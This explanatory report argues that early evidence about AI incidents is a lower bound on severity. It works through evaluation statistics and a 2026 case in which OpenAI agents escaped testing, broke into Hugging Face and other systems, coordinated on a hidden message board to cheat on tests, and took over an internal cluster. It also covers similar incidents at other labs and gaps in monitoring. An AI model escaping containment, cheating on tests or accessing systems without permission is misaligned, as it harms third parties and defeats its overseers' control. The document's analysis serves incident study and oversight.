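# Early evidence about AI incidents and capabilities as lower bounds on severity

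## What it means to call early evidence a lower bound

The first evidence about an AI incident or a new AI capability often shows only part of the harm or capability, because tests draw out less than a model can do and people find harms late. On this view, early evidence is a *lower bound*, meaning that the true quantity is at least as large, and people deciding how to respond should allow for more than has been found.

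A 2026 case illustrates how early evidence can be a lower bound. On 21 July, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which draws on NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made 27 cases public, according to the suit.

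These are one side's allegations, and comparing one incident with 80 probably exaggerates how incomplete the July announcement was, because the total runs into the autumn and may include events that had not yet happened in July. The gap between 27 and 80 does not have that problem, since both figures describe the same moment.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with those prompts, tools and number of attempts, and has no principled way to tell whether a better setup would have worked.

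*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out what a model can do, including through prompting, tools, further training and larger budgets. Much of it happens in the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test drew out and what more effort could draw out. This gap can be large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% when another team built a better harness for it.

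*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that the field now widely accepts that tests give only a lower bound on capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that because capability is "elicited, not intrinsic", developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model that omits these conditions is really a claim about one testing configuration.

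Eliciting harm from a model is often stronger evidence than failing to, but the difference shrinks as the test gets better at catching models of elevated risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines q₁ as the chance that a test procedure elicits harm from a model of elevated risk, and q₀ as the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A success multiplies the odds that the model is of elevated risk by q₁/q₀, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Often q₀ is close to zero, because a model that lacks a difficult skill is unlikely to display it by accident. A success is then close to proof, while a failure multiplies the odds by roughly 1 − q₁. If the procedure catches a model of elevated risk one time in ten, a failure reduces the odds to about 90% of their earlier value. If it catches nine in ten, a failure reduces them to about 10%.

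So a failure can be strong evidence, provided the tester knows q₁. The tester measures q₁ by running the same procedure on a reference model that certainly has the capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report q₁.

Testers' failure to elicit a dangerous capability could in principle be the strongest evidence when the risk is misuse, because misuse depends on how much people can get out of a model. If testers are better at this than any attacker, attackers won't in practice get more out of the model than testers did. Testers may have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart grant all this and still thought it extremely likely, in 2024, that evaluations were overlooking threats or eliciting too little. Testers also lose this advantage once the model's weights leak or its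 developer releases them.

A success on a benchmark is a lower bound on performance at tasks like those tested, but how well it predicts performance on messier work elsewhere is a separate question. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives reasons why benchmarks can overestimate capability, including that test tasks may closely resemble the tasks on which the model trained. Gaps in evaluation, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

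### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and never sees the dangerous behaviour. If the behaviour occurs with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n clean runs put the rate below about 3/n with the same confidence, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, recommends the rule when a trial detected no side effects, and also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for them was.

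The resources needed to apply the rule grow quickly as the behaviour gets rarer. In the table below, the middle column comes from the formula above and the right-hand column comes from Kaur.

| True rate per run | Chance that 300 runs all come out clean | Clean runs needed to exclude that rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |
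| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 |

Small samples tend to give an estimated failure rate of zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero with only a few samples per prompt, then rose, and stabilized only after a moderate number of repeats.

Clean results are still useful evidence, as Kaur argues. On Kaur's figures, 520 clean prompts shift the odds between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5% nearly fourteenfold towards the lower rate, which is substantial evidence about common harms. For rarer harms, the same clean run shifts the odds between 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of only about 1.3.

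The bound also covers nothing beyond the prompts and tools in the test. A model could behave well on every prompt of the kind that testers wrote and badly on a kind that they did not think of, and no number of clean runs on the former would limit the rate on the latter. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with some 9,000 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (That comparison concerns ordinary use. Deliberate attacks may look more like the benchmarks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.)

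The other weak point is the assumption that prompts are independent. Test writers tend to generate families of prompts from a modest number of templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the rest. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 1% to nearly 2%. Kaur presents this correction as an approximation, but such correlation certainly loosens the bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some published results from leading developers can't be put into such a formula directly because they rest on repeated attempts at the same task. It adds that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero events.

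### Why incident counts start low

An incident count has no fixed number of trials behind it, and many events never reach whoever keeps the count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and report it, and then a database must pick up the report. If each of these four stages let half the events through, one event in sixteen would reach the database. A lack of reports is informative only to the extent that people would have reported an event. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. No reports from 99% of a city's population is good evidence that burglary there is rare, but no reports from 10% is much weaker evidence.

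Some events go unnoticed. The *detection delay* is the time between an event and the moment someone responsible learns of it. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A delay of days is relatively short. In October, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had flagged two newly disclosed incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Some of that time may not be detection delay, because a company can know about an incident before disclosing it.

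Detection delay also distorts trends. For any given month, the *share found* (the fraction of real events that people have detected and recorded so far) rises as time passes. Last month's count is less complete than the count for the same month a year ago, so raw counts can appear to fall when nothing has improved.

Other events are noticed but not recognised as incidents. According to Infobae's summary of the suit, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June about agents searching for vulnerabilities, and the company mistook the activity for part of a capability test. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on the social network X for signs of AI systems covertly working against their users, notes that less technical users may not think such behaviour is worth mentioning. Developers inside companies may recognise it but stay silent because of confidentiality rules.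 The true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, and the study holds that nobody can tell how much higher without access to companies' internal monitoring.

Some harms also have no event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says it probably under-counts slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. Other events are known only to a company, which is what California alleges about the difference between 27 and 80. Public databases cannot capture that difference because they depend on media coverage, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies for the same reason. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate what is missing, but they rely on their own assumptions.

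### When a first count really is a lower bound

A low count is a lower bound only if the counted cases are true, the unit of counting stays the same, and further search can only add cases.

A count of AI incidents is a lower bound on harm only if the incidents are real and harmful, which can be hard to establish. If 20 entries on a list of 100 turn out to be mistaken or harmless, the list supports a bound of 80. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection whose definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near misses. An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened otherwise, and the evidence to settle that may not exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic mix harms that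 may have happened with harms the company prevented, for instance by banning an account.

The size of a figure depends on the unit counted, and the unit can easily change. By the suit's figures, the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, the work of about 700 agents, or 17,600 actions. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could log it as one event or as one event per family. Either choice is defensible, but if they switch between editions, the total will jump even if nobody has found anything new. Kaur gives a smaller example from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model, which reports problem responses to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is a rate per prompt. Readers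 can't use it to work out the rate per response, which is what a user would encounter.

A plain count of true, distinct events always meets the requirement that further search can only add cases, but many headline figures are not plain counts. Average severity is likely to fall as quieter cases come in, because the funnel favours acute and dramatic events. A percentage can rise or fall as its denominator grows. An estimate of how many people an event harmed may be based on how many were exposed, and investigation can reduce it. Reviewers can also reclassify findings, as in one labelling scheme described by Paeth and colleagues, which marks each finding as known or merely potential and lets editors upgrade or downgrade it later.

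Lower bounds on two companies' incidents, even if both are correct, don't show which company had more. If one company has found 80 incidents and another has found three, the second may have had more. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes, companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a high count can be a sign of diligence.

### Number, scope and peak severity

"It was worse than we thought" can refer to the *number* of events, their *scope* (which companies, agencies or people were affected) or their *peak severity* (how bad the worst single event was), and evidence for the three arrives at different times. The California case involves all three. The number of events went from one to more than 80. According to the state, the scope widened from Hugging Face to include code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health records. On peak severity,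 the complaint describes an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The number of incidents, their peak severity and their scope need not rise together. If eighty losses of control were all milder than the July attack, the number would have risen while peak severity stayed the same. The two critical incidents that Forlini reported are a reason not to assume that the worst event will surface early and the number will lag behind, even though dramatic harm is hard to miss. Scope tends to be the last to become clear because outsiders have to find out that they were affected, and Paeth and colleagues list the number of people definitively harmed among the facts that editors often cannot obtain. The distinction also matters for the response, because many small failures point to a fault in routine safeguards, while a single very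 bad one may call for action even if it never recurs.

With a lower bound, we know the true value is at least that high, but not how much higher it is. A count of 80 that meets every condition above is compatible with a true total of 81 or 8,000. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about safeguards, which must go beyond the capabilities that a test has demonstrated, though "we cannot be certain how far beyond". When specialists do apply a multiplier, it comes from outside the count. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, written for people who judge whether a drug caused a reported side effect, suggests repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to 10, to allow for under-reporting. The 10 is an assumption about how often people report side effects, which can't be worked out from the observed cases alone.

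## OpenAI's agent incidents: from one breach in July 2026 to more than 80 by November

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. At the time, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Four months later, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. In between, OpenAI revised its account several times and outsiders checked parts of it, so the case is a fairly direct test of whether early evidence is a lower bound on severity.

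### How the account of the July breach changed

Hugging Face's first count of what had happened on its own systems was nearly complete. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The count probably changed so little because Hugging Face had its own server logs and could search them straight away. It had no comparable view of the attacker and could not tell which model was behind the agent.

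On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. It called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary. In an update on 28 July, it said its ongoing review had found "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. The models had entered four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI had found nothing else of similar severity or scale.

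The incident looked larger after OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, summarized in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI on 19 July, which the July post had not mentioned. According to the technical report, OpenAI's agents had already used other people's credentials on Hugging Face on 13 and 26 May, although the company found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July breach.

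The figures for how many agents took part come from an outside investigation. An agent here is one running copy of a model with its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised shared message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

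This count covers only 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as the incident. The technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May, so more than 1,200 agents have probably used such a board.

The known harm to Hugging Face's customers stayed small throughout. IBTimes UK reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests the agents were trying to pass. The company found no effect on other models, datasets or packages that customers use.

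### The public figures and what they count

In September OpenAI began publishing incidents separately. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six on 16 September, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. By 26 September OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents had touched, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). On 16 October Forlini counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page. The table lists these figures in order, along with those from California's complaint.

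| Date (2026) | What became public | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | One incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI attributes the attack to its own models | The same incident |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports "a small number of cases" on other services | Uses of exposed credentials to enter accounts |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood find that 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack | Agents within one incident |
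| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six further reports | Incidents |
| 26 September | OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations | Organisations notified |
| 16 October | OpenAI's disclosure page lists 19 incidents | Incidents |
| 16 November | California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control and made 27 public | Incidents, as alleged |

These figures do not form a single series. In July, "a small number of cases" referred only to models that entered accounts with exposed credentials, while "more than 80" in November covered the wider category of losses of control during testing. OpenAI could have been right about the narrow category in July while knowing very little about the wide one.

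The number of organisations notified isn't the number harmed either. TechSpot notes that OpenAI also sends notices when it can't tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. By early October OpenAI had notified the operators of six Australian government websites, but public accounts described unauthorised access at only two. None of the figures in the table is a count of organisations harmed. The cases described in detail would support a count of only a handful. Some of the other notices were precautionary, and others reflect harm that nobody has described publicly.

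Incidents are also harder to count when OpenAI does not name the target. Forlini describes one in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not identify. An outsider who adds up notices, press reports and entries on the disclosure page may count such an incident twice.

Counting only incidents that occurred up to 21 July, when OpenAI made its announcement, avoids most of these problems. Forlini reports that most of the 19 incidents on the page in October had occurred in May or June, so at least ten had already happened by the announcement. The number of these earlier incidents known to the public rose from one, plus the few accounts mentioned a week later, to at least ten by mid-October. That increase came from finding and publishing older incidents, as the lower-bound view predicts, and not from new misbehaviour after July.

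### What California alleges and how OpenAI replied

California, which is suing OpenAI, made the figure of 80 public and says it came from the company. The state Attorney General's complaint adds that known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". No court has tested these allegations. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes, the 80 are cases that the company reported, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

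The state has not described these incidents consistently. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the Attorney General's office calling the Hugging Face breach "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". "Cyber incident" is a stronger description than a loss of control during testing, which could mean only that an agent briefly reached the internet and damaged nothing.

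The number of serious incidents among the 80 depends on what OpenAI meant by losing control. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* uses the term for an AI system acting outside its rules, goals or oversight in a way that makes it hard to stop, steer or reverse. It contrasts this with a United Nations scientific panel's definition, a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. Many of the 80 might meet the first definition but few the second. Outsiders can't tell which incidents meet either one because, according to the Attorney General's office, OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about them.

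The comparison between 80 and 27 has a similar weakness. If all 27 public incidents are among the 80, more than 53 were unpublished in November. If some of the 27 are milder events that OpenAI would not call a loss of control, the unpublished number is larger. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's total exceeds the number that outside researchers had found independently.

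The state and the company explain the gap differently. The complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation, and says it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, listing the technical report, the independent report, the notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own systems. The quoted statement neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80.

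Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a fuller answer later in November at a *New York Times* conference. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of the company's conduct. He said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work in response. He also argued that some risks only emerge when a system is used in real conditions. He may be right, but that doesn't answer the state's claim that OpenAI told the public less than it knew.

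The lawsuit uses another unit, the legal violation. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations quite differently, and the state also wants an injunction, which could cost the company far more.

### How long OpenAI took to find out

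The agents first broke into Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July, and OpenAI connected its own models to the breach on 20 July, a detection delay of nine days by that measure. OpenAI had still not made that connection on 17 July, when, according to its technical report, it wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's account of the discovery also differs from California's summary, in which OpenAI heard of the attack from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside the company. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced.

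The delay is much longer if counted from the earlier warnings. In late May, about eight weeks before the company made the connection, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. A second warning was the alert of 27 June, which the complaint says OpenAI mistook for part of a capability test. OpenAI's report confirms that staff linked the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. It also states that they had identified the improvised message board. Yet when agents caused an outage a week later, the leaders handling it did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

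The detection delay for this incident was between almost zero and eight weeks, depending on who counts as someone responsible. The people who first saw the behaviour lacked the authority, or perhaps the context, to treat it as an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the report as a list of signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI largely concedes this, writing that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

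Other incidents went unnoticed for longer. The four that OpenAI added to its page in mid-October all dated from June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September, at least 67 days later. The two incidents that OpenAI marked as critical were among these four. One was the download of hospital bed data, and in the other a model that was looking up public information accessed and changed internal systems.

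The most prominent delay in disclosure involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on the scheme's statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September, according to TechSpot. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced the incident.

TechSpot reported on 2 October that confirmed unauthorised access in Australia was limited to this portal. That evening OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website, again in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, says OpenAI found this on 29 September and informed the state after a 48-hour review. The company took three to four months to notice the access and about two days to report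 it, so a rule requiring faster reporting would have saved very little time in this case.

Detection appears to have become faster since then. California's complaint says that on 20 September an agent left its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the state's account, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had written in August that staff responding to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of these, the company missed its own deadline. It later paused training of its most powerful models.

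OpenAI blames the slow detection in July partly on gaps in monitoring coverage. It did not monitor models' written reasoning during the tests that led to the breach. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, and monitors usually do well on the cases their designers had in mind.

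### The search through old records

OpenAI is now conducting a *look-back review*, a search of about 50 petabytes of old records for events that people missed when they happened. El Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*, an Arabic-language report, relays OpenAI's estimate that one person would need about 66 million years of nonstop reading to finish that much English text. TechSpot reports that the review uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI expects the review to take months.

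The review's design affects what it can find. AI systems filter the records first, and human investigators examine only what the filter selects, so they never see an event it misses. OpenAI built some of its detection methods on the July incident, so the review is probably better at finding events that resemble that one. It also targets activity on external systems that nobody explicitly asked for, so misbehaviour that stayed inside OpenAI, such as the capture of its research cluster, may surface only through other channels.

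OpenAI is reviewing the records month by month, which makes trends hard to read. Most of the published incidents date from May and June. There are good reasons to think those months were worse, since OpenAI was training several new research models then and tightened its controls after July. But investigators have also found a larger share of the incidents in months they have finished reviewing. The sources don't say which months those are, so a low count for the spring or for August is not yet good evidence that few incidents happened then.

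Outsiders have sometimes discovered incidents first. Hugging Face detected the original breach on its own systems. In September, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German programming wiki to exchange information, as TechSpot recounts. The agents had left traces on public pages. Outside researchers cannot see private databases or OpenAI's logs, so their discoveries are probably weak evidence of how often agents misbehaved in places that only the company can see. They are better evidence that OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete, since two months after the July breach those disclosures still lacked cases that outsiders could find.

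### Whether the first breach is still the worst

The number and scope of known incidents rose greatly between July and November, but the severity of the worst one changed much less. OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. TechSpot and El Balad reported that this was still its position in early October, after the review had begun to find older cases.

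Later disclosures have not changed that ranking. On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran them. The intention the scripts imply is worrying, but they caused no known harm.

The first breach may have been found first because it was so severe. The agents attacked a company with its own security team and good logs for two and a half days. Altman recalled that a member of OpenAI's security staff told him they had seen nothing like it in their career. If people notice severe incidents sooner than mild ones, the first to become public will often be the worst, and later discoveries will add to the count without being more severe. In that case, a single dramatic incident is fairly good evidence of how severe incidents get, though poor evidence of how many there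 are.

That reasoning works best for harm that is easy to notice. The hospital data case, which OpenAI marked as critical, took months to come out. A victim may not notice when someone quietly copies records, so the lack of a worse case by November is weaker evidence about data theft than about attacks that disrupt a service.

The ranking also depends on OpenAI's own judgement and its criterion in July, which was whether agents had compromised a whole platform. Someone more concerned with privacy might rank the government health sites higher. California's complaint refers to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", although press accounts of the Australian case describe a statistics portal and do not mention patient records. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave more weight to events inside OpenAI, where he said agents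 had taken control of a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. OpenAI treats that as separate from the Hugging Face attack and reports no effect on customer data.

Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies on 18 November, over signs that agents had entered banks' networks without authorisation. Her office has been collecting access logs from banks, which it has not named, and has yet to decide whether to bring charges. The report also mentions that in October large banks blocked third-party agents from logging in to customers' accounts to make transfers, a separate problem that is easy to confuse with a break-in. As of late November, the claim that the first breach was the worst still stood, but it may not stand for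 long if investigators confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into a bank.

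## What Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute found when they looked

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. It began searching old test records on 23 July and by the next day had found break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months before anyone looked. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

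More cases became public over the next two months. The detection delay is the gap between the second and third columns of the table.

| Who reported the case | When it happened (2026) | When someone responsible knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute, one test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
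| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta | By late July | By late July | By mid-September |
| Google, three companies | May | By late July | About 18 September |

Anthropic's fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took the longest to detect, about seven months. The July search had missed a set of records because Anthropic did not realise that the models in those tests could reach the internet. Anthropic found the records in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* dates the disclosure to 9 September.

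Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during tests by Irregular, an outside firm that checks AI models for developers. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. So the last seven weeks or so of the delay before the public knew came from a choice about publication, not from slow detection.

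By then, Meta had also disclosed a case from Irregular's tests. According to ETV Bharat, Meta says its model did not escape a secure test environment or carry out an advanced attack.

### How search effort drives a count

The number of incidents a company has found is roughly the number that happened, times the fraction of its records that someone has searched, times the chance that the search detects an incident. Until 23 July, Anthropic had searched almost none of the relevant records, so its count was zero, although all four incidents had already happened. It then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found the fourth in records it had overlooked.

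Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million records, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Because such a large increase in records turned up no more, the count is probably close to complete, at least for severe incidents in which a model reached the internet.

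How close depends on how often the search misses incidents, and it was tested on only four known cases. If it catches a fraction r of severe incidents, the chance that it catches all four is r⁴, which falls to 5% when r is about 47%. Catching all four is therefore consistent with missing half of severe incidents. The search could do worse still on unfamiliar cases, because Anthropic's staff knew what the four looked like when they designed it, and all four came from tests built by the same outside firm. Another of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four.

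A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, may not have searched, or, as Google's case shows, may know of some and not have published them. Anthropic's statement that it found "no others" is informative because the company said how many records it searched and how. When a developer has published neither, its silence is almost no evidence that it had no incidents.

Counts from companies that did search are hard to compare as well. California says OpenAI has made 27 incidents public, compared with Anthropic's four, but OpenAI's disclosures include mild events, such as an agent writing a script it never ran. Anthropic's statement covers only events about as bad as the four it described, so nobody outside the company knows how many milder ones its 481 million records contain.

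Reports can count the same incidents differently. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* describes four instances involving three companies. It lists the company that shared its name with Gemini's fictional target separately from the one whose password Gemini guessed, but The Business Times describes these as the same break-in.

### A measured rate: 10 runs in 122

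The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a fixed number of test runs and reviewed all of them, so a rate can be calculated. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents in one of its hacking tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and the project's human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed cases on the same day, 4 August.

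AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The rate per run is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI also published enough detail to work out a rate for each of the two models involved. (The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.)

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
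|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure of 8.2% is an average across models, weighted by the number of runs AISI gave each one. It would have been higher if more of those runs had used Mythos 5.

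The intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. If all nine Mythos 5 runs had followed from the first, the evidence would be closer to one spontaneous event in 43 runs (about 2%) than to nine.

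None of these rates can be applied to ordinary use. To see the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks this may have encouraged the behaviour but does not fully explain it, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. It says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

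The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, so an early rate from a permissive test can be too high, whereas an early count is more likely to be too low. A low rate can still mean many events, because people use these models far more often than AISI tests them. If the rate were one ten-thousandth of AISI's, a hundred million runs would produce about 820 events.

In Anthropic's July figures, six of 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents. That is about one in 23,500, roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate. Much of the difference could come from the definitions. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action. The most serious attempts by AISI's agents failed, so AISI's rate might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

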